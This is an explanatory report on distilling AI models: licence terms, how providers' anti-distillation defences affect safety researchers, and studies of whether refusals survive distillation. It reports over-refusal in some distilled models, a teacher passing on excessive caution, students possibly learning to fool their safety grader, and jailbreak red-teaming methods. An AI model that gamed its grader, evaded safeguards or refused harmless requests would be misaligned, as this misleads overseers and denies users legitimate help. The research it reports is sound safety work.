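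A startup with no Anthropic or OpenAI account could train a commercial chatbot on all 10,000 rows and would only have to credit the group for the prompts. A startup that uses Claude in its own product should drop the 4,000 refusals or ask Anthropic first. It can probably keep the labels even if it is also an OpenAI customer, because OpenAI's clause probably doesn't cover another customer's output. If Llama 3.1 had written the 6,000 answers instead of GPT-OSS, either startup might also have to follow Meta's naming rule, depending on whether the licence binds someone who only downloaded the answers.

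## Effects on open safety research

Most of the documented effects on safety research arise when a group collects answers from a provider's model to build a dataset. A good licence helps the people who download the dataset, but it does not help the group collect those answers. Researchers worry about the competing-model clauses, but providers' measures against misuse and distillation seem to have disrupted their work more.

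### Caution over publishing and reuse

Researchers who want to follow the terms may struggle to work out what they require. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most extensive. Google had spread its terms over so many products that it was hard to tell which applied to Gemini. The companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, and where the wording is vague, researchers have to guess what the company meant. The paper includes no survey, so its findings explain why researchers might hold back but not how many do.

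In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) draw on informal discussions among people who test AI models. They describe researchers who delay publishing their findings or share them only with close contacts, and an incentive to study less offensive attacks, such as ones that produce text rather than images. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred altogether. The sample also consists largely of people who want the companies to change their policies.

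These worries are mostly about publishing attacks. There is less evidence that competing-model clauses have stopped anyone from publishing or reusing outputs. The team behind the Tamil model Agaram did change its design to keep frontier models out of the answers it trained on. But about a fifth of the open safety datasets released in 2023 and 2024 consist of model-written prompts. The terms did not end this practice, though a count of published datasets can't include any that cautious groups withheld.

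Several observers, including Toner and Interconnects, describe academic distillation as common or tolerated. On this view, the clauses have little practical effect on researchers. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as extraction on behalf of foreign adversaries and related entities, which excludes most university groups. Henderson and Lemley list the chilling of good-faith research among the reasons not to enforce the terms, but they found no enforcement beyond account suspensions.

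This view is probably right for training and publishing, but it fits adversarial testing less well because a provider can close an account without going to court.

### Suspended accounts and closed regions

Longpre and colleagues called enforcement of OpenAI's usage policy "often lax", but they knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. Their one public example is the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

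Longpre and colleagues connect these suspensions with tests that usage policies forbid, not with training on outputs. A suspension can harm more than the study that prompted it, because researchers often need the same account for other work, and colleagues who hear about it may narrow their own plans. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven developers they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

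Enforcement has since become faster and more automatic. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. Accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Red-teamers expect many of their requests to fail, so this makes testing more expensive. There is no public count of how many banned accounts belonged to researchers.

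Regional blocks exclude some researchers regardless of what they study. A researcher in Shanghai who wants to compare Claude's refusals with Qwen's has no permitted way to query Claude from there, and academics who use the same proxy services as distillers risk the same bans. Identity checks are a smaller obstacle, mainly for people who cannot or do not want to give their real names. Neither effect has been reliably measured.

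### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

The best-documented loss is access to reasoning traces, because providers withhold them on purpose. Safety researchers read these traces to find out why a model gave an answer. If a model declines to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, its trace may show whether it judged the request harmful or suspected a test, even though the final answer could be identical in both cases.

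OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracting a model's protected reasoning can reveal "information withheld from the final answer". OpenAI gives this as a reason to guard the reasoning, but outside evaluators need the same information. In a personal blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) adds that reasoning is not always reliable but is often the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong.

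The summaries that Anthropic and Google provide instead of full reasoning traces may be enough to follow a model's general approach, but a researcher cannot check what a summary leaves out.

Researchers could once try to trick a model into repeating its reasoning, but this now rarely works. According to O'Shei, in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. These figures measure success against distillers, but the same defences apply to all users, including safety researchers.

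Anthropic's system blocks, for example, requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. According to 许, it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. That rate presumably describes ordinary traffic. It could be much higher for a study of how Claude explains its own decisions, because the study's requests look like extraction. Researchers who use models as graders have a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum lists asking a model to critique or grade reasoning traces as an extraction method, while noting that researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models.

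The restrictions may also make results harder to replicate. Anthropic limits the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the organisation that requested it, so one university probably could not resume another's saved conversations with the reasoning intact.

### Answers altered without notice

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends altering answers to "suspected" distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want this done in "high-confidence" cases and without telling the user. Researchers could easily receive altered answers if suspicion is enough, but they might avoid this under a high-confidence threshold.

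Suppose a research group asks a model to label 10,000 messages as harmful or harmless, and the unaltered model would agree with human raters 95% of the time. After 4,000 messages the provider flags the account, and the altered labels agree with the raters only 85% of the time. The group would measure

$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 85\% = 89\%$$

and publish this as the model's accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. A larger sample would make the result worse. With 20,000 messages the measured figure would fall to 87%, and the standard error would shrink further. If the group compared this model with another provider's and only one of the two providers altered its answers, readers would mistake the provider's countermeasure for a difference between the models. Anyone who later trained a filter on the published labels would inherit the errors.

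The group could check for tampering by sending the same messages from a second account, but identical prompts from several accounts are a sign of distillation. The accused Chinese companies reportedly already test for tampering, so a covert change may be more likely to mislead a university than the companies it is meant for.

Providers could reduce the risk by telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when they alter answers, but the advisory's three headline recommendations mention neither group. A warning would reach only people the provider already knows, so a doctoral student with a new account would still receive altered answers without knowing it.

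Altered model answers could spoil a safety study, though no case is publicly known. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since users are not supposed to notice the alterations.

### What providers offer instead

Some companies give selected researchers a less restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made "more permissive" for authorised security work and offers only to vetted security companies and researchers. These users avoid many refusals, and vetting gives OpenAI a reason to trust requests from them that would otherwise look dangerous.

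Longpre and colleagues consider such programmes useful but inadequate. Companies often don't tell applicants they have been rejected, and people with contacts inside a company seem to do better. A company can also favour researchers who share its views. Longpre and colleagues were discussing access for more than cybersecurity research, but the selection problem is the same.

Anthropic's terms provide for written permission, but relying on it has a similar weakness. A group that hopes to publish unflattering results about Claude would need approval from the company it is studying.

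Providers also publish some safety material that outsiders can use without collecting model outputs. Toner credits OpenAI and Anthropic with voluntarily sharing versions of the specifications that describe how their models should behave. A developer could have people or an open-weight model write refusals that follow these specifications. The specifications don't include thousands of worked examples, so the developer would still have to pay for those and check them.

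Toner argues that worries about intellectual property should not become an excuse for secrecy about risk. The information that the public most needs, such as test results and the reasons a company considers its models safe, overlaps little with trade secrets. That argument supports publishing more evaluations, but it supports giving researchers full reasoning traces less strongly, because distillers want those too.

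### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish conduct that follows agreed rules. Security researchers already rely on such promises when they look for flaws in software, and Longpre and colleagues proposed extending them to tests of AI models. They drafted two commitments for companies:

- Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim for circumventing technical protections, and waive conflicting terms for that research only.
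- Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an independently reviewed access programme and an appeals process, and reinstate accounts that it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, delete other people's private data, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and not publish them if doing so would break the law.

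The main dispute is over who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security research, but both reserved the right to decide this themselves. Longpre and colleagues argue that this leaves a company free to punish research it dislikes.

One objection is that malicious users would also call themselves researchers. The legal commitment handles this fairly well, because a court could look at what the person did and refuse to protect anyone who broke the rules. Preventing suspensions is harder, since a company has to decide while suspicious prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits approve researchers and issue them access keys. The company could trace misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for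 research on Meta's social media data. Companies could still undermine the arrangement by choosing only friendly partners.

By March 2024 OpenAI had adopted part of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In November 2025 all five providers that Davidson and colleagues studied prohibited abuse of their platforms, in many cases including attempts to breach a model's guardrails. A separate policy can waive such rules, but the main terms did not contain the kind of general protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

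The proposal would do little for people who train on outputs. Its waiver covers investigating a model's behaviour, so it should protect a group that collects 10,000 answers to measure how often Claude refuses. It probably would not protect the same group for fine-tuning a chatbot on those answers. Anthropic also says that distillers used its educational and security-research programmes to set up false accounts, which makes the proposal harder to argue for. Keys that an institution vouches for would at least help with that problem.

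### Open-weight teachers

Researchers can avoid the account problem by running a model themselves. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular because nobody could cut off a researcher who had downloaded the weights. Researchers also need a model that stays the same throughout a study and often need access to its logits, which providers of closed models rarely give.

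Safeguards on hosted models are another reason to switch to self-hosted ones. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and the company wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that frontier models behind commercial APIs refused requests containing real attack commands, and that a self-hosted model provided an alternative. The providers' safeguards caused these refusals, not their terms on outputs, but a group that wanted a hosted model to label real attack data could also be refused. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models reject.

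A teacher model with an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence offers considerably more legal certainty. However, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba and Moonshot trained their models on Claude's answers, so a group that chooses Qwen or Kimi to avoid Anthropic's terms may still pass some of Claude's habits to its student model, though Anthropic would have no obvious contract claim against the group.

How much the switch lowers quality is much less certain. Agaram, which avoided frontier teachers in fine-tuning, beat an earlier Indian model, Sarvam-1, in all six translation directions that Kumaresan and colleagues tested. Agaram's refusals are unreliable, but its small size may explain this just as well as the choice of teacher does.

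Access to full reasoning may partly make up for using a weaker teacher. 许 reports that Anthropic found a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. An open-weight teacher provides complete traces, so a somewhat weaker one might teach as well as a frontier model that shows only summaries of its reasoning. This is a guess from coding results, and learning to refuse may depend far less on full reasoning.

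Researchers cannot substitute another model when the frontier model is the subject of the study. They prefer to test systems that millions of people use, because flaws in them pose an immediate risk. A group can learn a lot about refusals from a model on its own computers, but to find out whether prompts can get Claude or GPT to explain a nerve agent, it has to test those models directly.

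## Whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer when our models are distilled by an unauthorized lab". In February it had said, more cautiously, that distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It published no test results for either statement.

Much of what protects Claude from misuse is outside the model, including account bans, identity checks and filters that block dangerous requests. A student learns only from the text its developer collects, so it cannot learn these protections. When a filter blocks a question about a deadly virus, the developer may not receive a refusal to train on.

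Claude also declines some requests itself, because Anthropic trained it to. Those refusals are ordinary text, so a student could learn them. Most distillers don't collect them, though. The campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude seldom has a reason to refuse. Researchers have tested whether a student learns to refuse from a teacher's refusals, and whether a student that already refused still does after training on a teacher's harmless answers.

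### Copying o1-mini's refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make small open-weight models safer. They sent 28,190 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, whose output probabilities are not available, and trained three models on its answers by supervised fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, here with about 0.5% as many parameters.

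They then tested the models on 3,150 new prompts, again in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The table gives the number of unsafe answers. The repeat runs differ only in their random starting conditions.

| Model | Before training | After training, main run | After training, average of repeat runs | After training on simple refusals only |
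|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 98 (3.1%) | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (12.5%) | 438 (13.9%) | 390 (12.4%) | 186 (5.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 180 (5.7%) | 261 (8.3%) | 272 (8.6%) | 127 (4.0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 158 (5.0%) | 680 (21.6%) | 622 (19.7%) | 377 (12.0%) |

Gemma gave about four times as many unsafe answers as before, and Qwen about one and a half times as many. Both results held up over five runs. Llama's 44 extra unsafe answers were noise, since its four runs averaged a slightly lower unsafe rate than the original model. (The paper gives that average as 12.73%, but its figures yield 12.37%.) In three of the four Llama runs, the share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to about 71% because more answers were invalid, so those runs made the model less coherent without making it safer.

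Qwen's safety deteriorated most in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.0% to 14.1%. The training data contained no Swahili, and most of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid before training. After training, more of them made sense and more were unsafe.

### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suspect that three problems made each other worse, but they could directly test only one, the kind of answers that o1-mini gave. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, sorted all 28,190 answers. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning technically safe but deeply engaged with a dangerous subject. The other 9.7% fitted neither description and included any answers that complied with a harmful request.

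One prompt asked whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher condemned him, mentioned the Autobahn and lower unemployment, and explained why nobody could separate these from his crimes. The trained Gemma copied the structure of a nuanced answer but not the judgement behind it, listing Hitler's ideas, including antisemitism, with some explanation of their appeal.

The researchers' second explanation is that students exaggerate their teacher's flaws. The teacher answered 3.1% of the test prompts unsafely. If it failed as often on the training prompts, nearly 900 of the supposedly safe examples taught the students to comply. The evidence that students exaggerate such flaws rather than merely copy them comes from earlier work on bias, not from this experiment.

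The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task overwrites older abilities. All three models also got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 70.43% to 62.62%, Gemma's from 60.58% to 52.99% and Qwen's from 92.12% to 87.49%. The students were trained on o1-mini's answers without its hidden reasoning, so they may have learned the wording of refusals and lost some of their earlier training in when to refuse. Given a Korean prompt about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini refused outright, while the trained Llama replied with handling precautions.

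To test the first explanation, the researchers retrained the students on simple refusals alone. Llama then gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as the original model, and Qwen also became safer. Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before any training. Filtering the data also removed answers that fitted neither category, so part of the gain may come from removing answers that simply complied. Mathematics scores stayed low.

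A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the improvement does not show whether the students began to refuse harmless questions. Publishers of refusal data could still let others do the same clean-up by labelling each answer as a short refusal or a nuanced one. Trainers who drop the nuanced answers lose examples of how to help safely with a sensitive subject, which a useful chatbot also needs.

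The experiment had no comparison group trained on human-written refusals or unrelated text, so it can't separate the effect of o1-mini's answers from the effect of any further training.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that already refused harmful requests, each with a larger model from its own family as the teacher. The training data were about 15,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The loss gave equal weight to producing the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

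They ran the training in two formats. The chat format puts special markers around each message to show whether the user or the model is speaking, as a deployed chatbot does, and the plain text format leaves them out. All the tests used the chat format. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, on two standard tests.

| Student | Test | Before | After training in chat format | After training in plain text |
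|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 30.86 | 27.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18 | 39.75 | 29.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 51.36 | 19.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56 | 19.56 | 14.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 40.99 | 34.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69 | 30.81 | 17.81 |

Students trained in chat format became much more compliant, plausibly because every training example followed the chat markers with a helpful answer and none showed a refusal. Training on plain text did less damage, but the students also learned less from it. Llama's score for how closely its answers to ordinary instructions matched good ones rose from 19.84 to 29.03 with chat training, but only to 24.75 with plain text.

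Budathoki and colleagues' figures suggest that the harm comes from using the chat format for both student and teacher, although they conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Gemma answered 51.36% of the SORRY-Bench requests when both used the chat format. It answered 18.33% when only the student did, slightly less than when neither did.

The teacher may not matter much. Fine-tuning on the same instructions in chat format without a teacher raised SORRY-Bench scores to 53.18% for Gemma and 41.67% for Qwen, about the same as distillation. Llama was the exception, scoring 22.50% on HarmBench without a teacher and 39.75% with one.

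### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, DeepSeek published a series of Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on reasoning traces from R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model did worse than the original on every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that safety declined across the series.

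The most striking figure comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 32 open models by researchers at Huawei. Under one type of attack, which adds text to the end of the prompt to nudge the model into complying, distillation raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-70B on the 520 requests in the AdvBench test from 7.9% to 58.6%. Under the same attack, distillation made Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B more resistant. DeepSeek had built the distilled Qwen2.5-32B from a version without instruction training, which would have had few refusals to lose.

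Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Their safety score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate, fell from 80% to 20%. Other behaviour moved in different directions:

- The toxicity score on neutral prompts rose only from 17.72% to 20.28%.
- The share of stereotyped answers on neutral prompts doubled, from 4.91% to 10.50%.
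- When a prompt contained examples that encouraged the model to leak personal data, the distilled models leaked it 49.70% of the time, against 96.53% before.
- The distilled models refused 32.00% of ordinary moral questions, against 0.52% before.

The distilled models therefore complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, which a single safety score would hide.

The students lost refusals even though DeepSeek owned the teacher and so had permission to distil it. A student secretly trained on Claude's coding answers would probably lose refusals in the same way, which fits Anthropic's claim. But the cause would be the training data, so an authorised lab using the same data would have the same problem. Either lab could also retrain its student to refuse afterwards.

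### Cases where safe behaviour did pass on

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* measures the damage to the R1 series, then reports that targeted safety training made the distilled models safer than even the safer base models, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 15,000 reasoning traces under explicit instructions about when to refuse, then trained R1's own distilled models on them. The models became better at resisting harmful requests and jailbreaks and kept their reasoning ability, which the team attributes to training data that stayed close to what the models already wrote. The o1-mini experiment lacked several of these advantages, since its teacher had no special instructions, the teacher's reasoning was hidden, and the students came from other companies.

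The instructions to the teacher can also be improved. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reused the RealSafe instructions, found that they did not address overthinking and inconsistency in the answers, and introduced a new version that did.

Refusals that a student learns from a teacher may not last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose makers built safety in from the start of training by rewriting risky web pages and turning the worst into refusals. The student was an ordinary model of the same size. After the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned every model on harmless school mathematics and measured attack success again, averaged over four tests.

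| How the student learned to refuse | Attack success before mathematics | Attack success after mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| From text that SafeLM wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| From its own text, with an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| From its own text, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
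| SafeLM itself, after the same safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

Copying SafeLM's text produced an almost perfectly safe student, but the refusals eroded after one round of mathematics. This matters for open-weight students, because anyone can fine-tune them further. The successful method was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. With $q_t(v)$ for the student's probability of token $v$ at position $t$ and $p_t(v)$ for the teacher's, the loss is

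$$\sum_t\sum_v q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Suppose the student begins its answer to the question about the neighbour's lock with "Sure" half the time, while the teacher would do so 2% of the time. That word adds $0.5\times\log(0.5/0.02)\approx 1.6$ to the loss, so training strongly discourages it. A word the student hardly ever uses adds almost nothing. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that this suits safety training, because stopping the student from breaking the rules matters more than teaching it every acceptable answer.

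The method also passed some of SafeLM's safety on to larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an attack success rate of 11.86%, compared with 16.66% for the same model with ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which rules out Claude and GPT as teachers. Even with those probabilities, it may not preserve safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an anonymous conference submission in which matching a teacher's probabilities damaged safety more than copying its text did.

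In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a modified copy of the student as the teacher instead of an outside model. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. The researchers added that direction to the copy, which then refused everything, including harmless requests. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability rose most in the copy's refusals and trained the student to match the copy on those tokens only, using 100 harmful prompts.

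The average attack success rate over seven tests fell from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell less for Llama-3.2-3B, from 5.26% to 4.06%, and for Llama-3-8B, from 3.75% to 3.54%. Average scores on general abilities changed by less than one percentage point. The Qwen3 student still won 94.78% of comparisons on ordinary instructions, down from 96.02%, so it had not begun to refuse everything as its teacher does.

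SafeSteer shows that distillation can strengthen refusals with few resources and without severely damaging a model. It offers little evidence on whether Claude's refusals could pass to another company's model, because its teacher was a steered copy of the student with no additional knowledge.

### Choosing a teacher and a student

A safer teacher does not reliably make a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers and had them write out how a safety policy applied to each of about 41,000 prompts. They removed the policy and the unsafe answers, then trained six students on what was left. Larger teachers wrote safer answers, but the students' safety did not rise consistently with the teacher's size or ability.

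The strongest student, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, lost between 48% and 57% of its general ability when its teacher was a weak model with only 1.5 billion.

Much of the remaining unsafe behaviour came from the student's original model. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a student had failed, more than half were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before training. Choosing the answer whose internal state least resembled the original model's cut attack success by 28.2% to 35.4% on three tests, but somewhat reduced performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

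A teacher can also pass on excessive caution. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and its student only 10%, so copying the teacher would have made the student refuse more of them. With a different prompt template, the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%, so copying the teacher would have made the student refuse fewer. A developer who checks only whether the teacher declines dangerous requests would miss these effects on harmless ones.

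Instead of an outside teacher, some researchers use a copy of the student that has been given written safety rules. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) traces failures of this method to the copy, whose answers become less expressive as well as safer under the rules. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance on later tokens collapses once the student has begun an unsafe answer. It also reports that the rules change the teacher's style, so much of the training goes into copying wording unrelated to safety.

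A student can pick up traits from a teacher that someone has tampered with, even when the training data is unrelated to those traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) calls this effect subliminal learning.

The student's size seems to matter less than its family and training. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger students, the unsafe answers from Llama-2-13B rose from about 100 to 365, those from Gemma-3-12B from about 150 to 365, and those from Qwen3-14B only from about 216 to 243. Li, Zhen and colleagues also found no consistent link between size and safety across their 32 models. According to *aiXamine* (2026), models with the same base but different distillation pipelines often differ more in safety than models from different companies.

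### Tests and automated judges

The choice of test can change the conclusion. Distillation in chat format raised Llama's attack success rate by 27.57 percentage points on HarmBench but by only 2.01 on AdvBench. After mathematics training, the student that learned from SafeLM had an attack success rate of 5.16% on the four main tests and 21.40% on a fifth set of harmful questions with a different judge. The latter was still lower than the 38.40% for ordinary safety training on the same set.

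Some studies score reasoning models more strictly than ordinary ones. Li, Zhen and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer is harmful. Under that rule, Qwen3-32B failed on 21.88% of the prompts in one test, although only 13.30% of its final answers were harmful. An ordinary model has no trace to check, so part of the gap between distilled models and their originals may come from the scoring rule.

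Nearly all these results also depend on a model as the judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people on 300 answers. People marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, but similar totals do not show that they marked the same answers. People judged about 45% of the sample unsafe, roughly three times the rate in the full test, so the sample was probably not random.

The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 grade a full set of Llama's answers. It rated 478 of them unsafe, while GPT-4o rated 417 unsafe. That difference of 61 is larger than Llama's rise of 44 in the main run, but far too small to explain Gemma's collapse.

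Li, Zhen and colleagues took nine votes from the same judge, which evens out random errors but not a consistent bias. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same model, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training data, reward the students in a later stage of training and grade the results. Their students may therefore have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe, including harmful ones it fails to recognise, and its grades would not show this.

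## Which capabilities and unintended traits pass to the student

Developers who train a chatbot on another model's answers usually want that model's skill at coding or mathematics more than its refusals. Officials and researchers disagree about how much of that skill the newly trained model, called the student, gains. Students can also pick up unintended traits, sometimes from data that looks harmless.

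### From style to ability

In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students learned to sound like ChatGPT, but their knowledge and reasoning hardly improved. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the research, 25 to 150 million tokens of such data gave a 13-billion-parameter student essentially no gain.

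Distillers now want worked solutions more than chat answers, and student models can learn more from them. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) took a large model's correct solutions to science questions, had a second model reword them, and trained three small models on the result. On new questions from the same exam, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 20 percentage points, Ministral-8B gained 8 to 10, and Granite-4.1-8B gained about 3, which was within the noise. But in the main experiment, which didn't reword the solutions, most students' scores barely changed on GPQA, a harder science test.

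After distillation, many developers continue with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" for this stage, with the big gains coming from the model's own attempts. CNAS also describes this sequence but thinks the start matters a great deal, because a stronger student solves more problems and so has more successes to learn from.

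A frontier model can also grade the attempts. CNAS notes that checking a sum takes no skill, but judging whether a program has been translated correctly into another language takes a lot. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that such grading adds much, because the graders are unreliable and Chinese labs could not afford to use a model like Fable for this.

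A student can eventually surpass its teacher at some tasks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) responds to the White House memorandum by arguing that distilled models no longer consistently fall short of the originals, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as an example.

### How much Chinese developers gain

The NSA, FBI and CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy in a September 2026 advisory, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Toner told senators in April that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays, and that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Toner thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including the developers' own innovations.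 The agencies wrote five months later and may have seen classified evidence.

Public measurements mostly track the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In a separate comparison, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A short, steady lag would make sense if Chinese labs copied each American release after it came out, but also if they read the same research and had fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on richer labs' models as one of three ways to catch up, along with finding better methods and replicating other people's.

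CNAS makes the fullest public case that distillation has a large effect, but it concedes that outsiders can't measure the effect directly. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead relies on indirect evidence. It argues that companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to run such large campaigns for nothing, and notes that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". Chinese models also come closer to American ones in science and software than in abstract puzzles, though CNAS admits that the same pattern would appear if the companies had simply focused on skills that sell.

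CNAS says that even a third of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 would exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude", which is too strong. Lambert estimates that the exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion. A third of the total is therefore 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. DeepSeek was also one of three companies involved and accounted for under 1% of the exchanges. By the same estimate, that is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

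Other researchers look for traces of a teacher in the student. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* measures how often models get confused about their own identity and how closely their answers resemble other models' answers. Most well-known models scored high, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as the exceptions. Doubao's low score is consistent with reports that its developer, ByteDance, banned distillation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* lists Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 at or near the top. But resemblance can also come from chatbot text on the web, and it doesn't show how much ability a model gained from distillation.

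The public evidence supports the claim that distillation helps, but not that it is the core of any lab's strategy. The providers' newer defences may settle the question. If the agencies are right, the gap should widen as Chinese labs lose access to good training data. The reported delay to GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on those defences, is a first hint of this.

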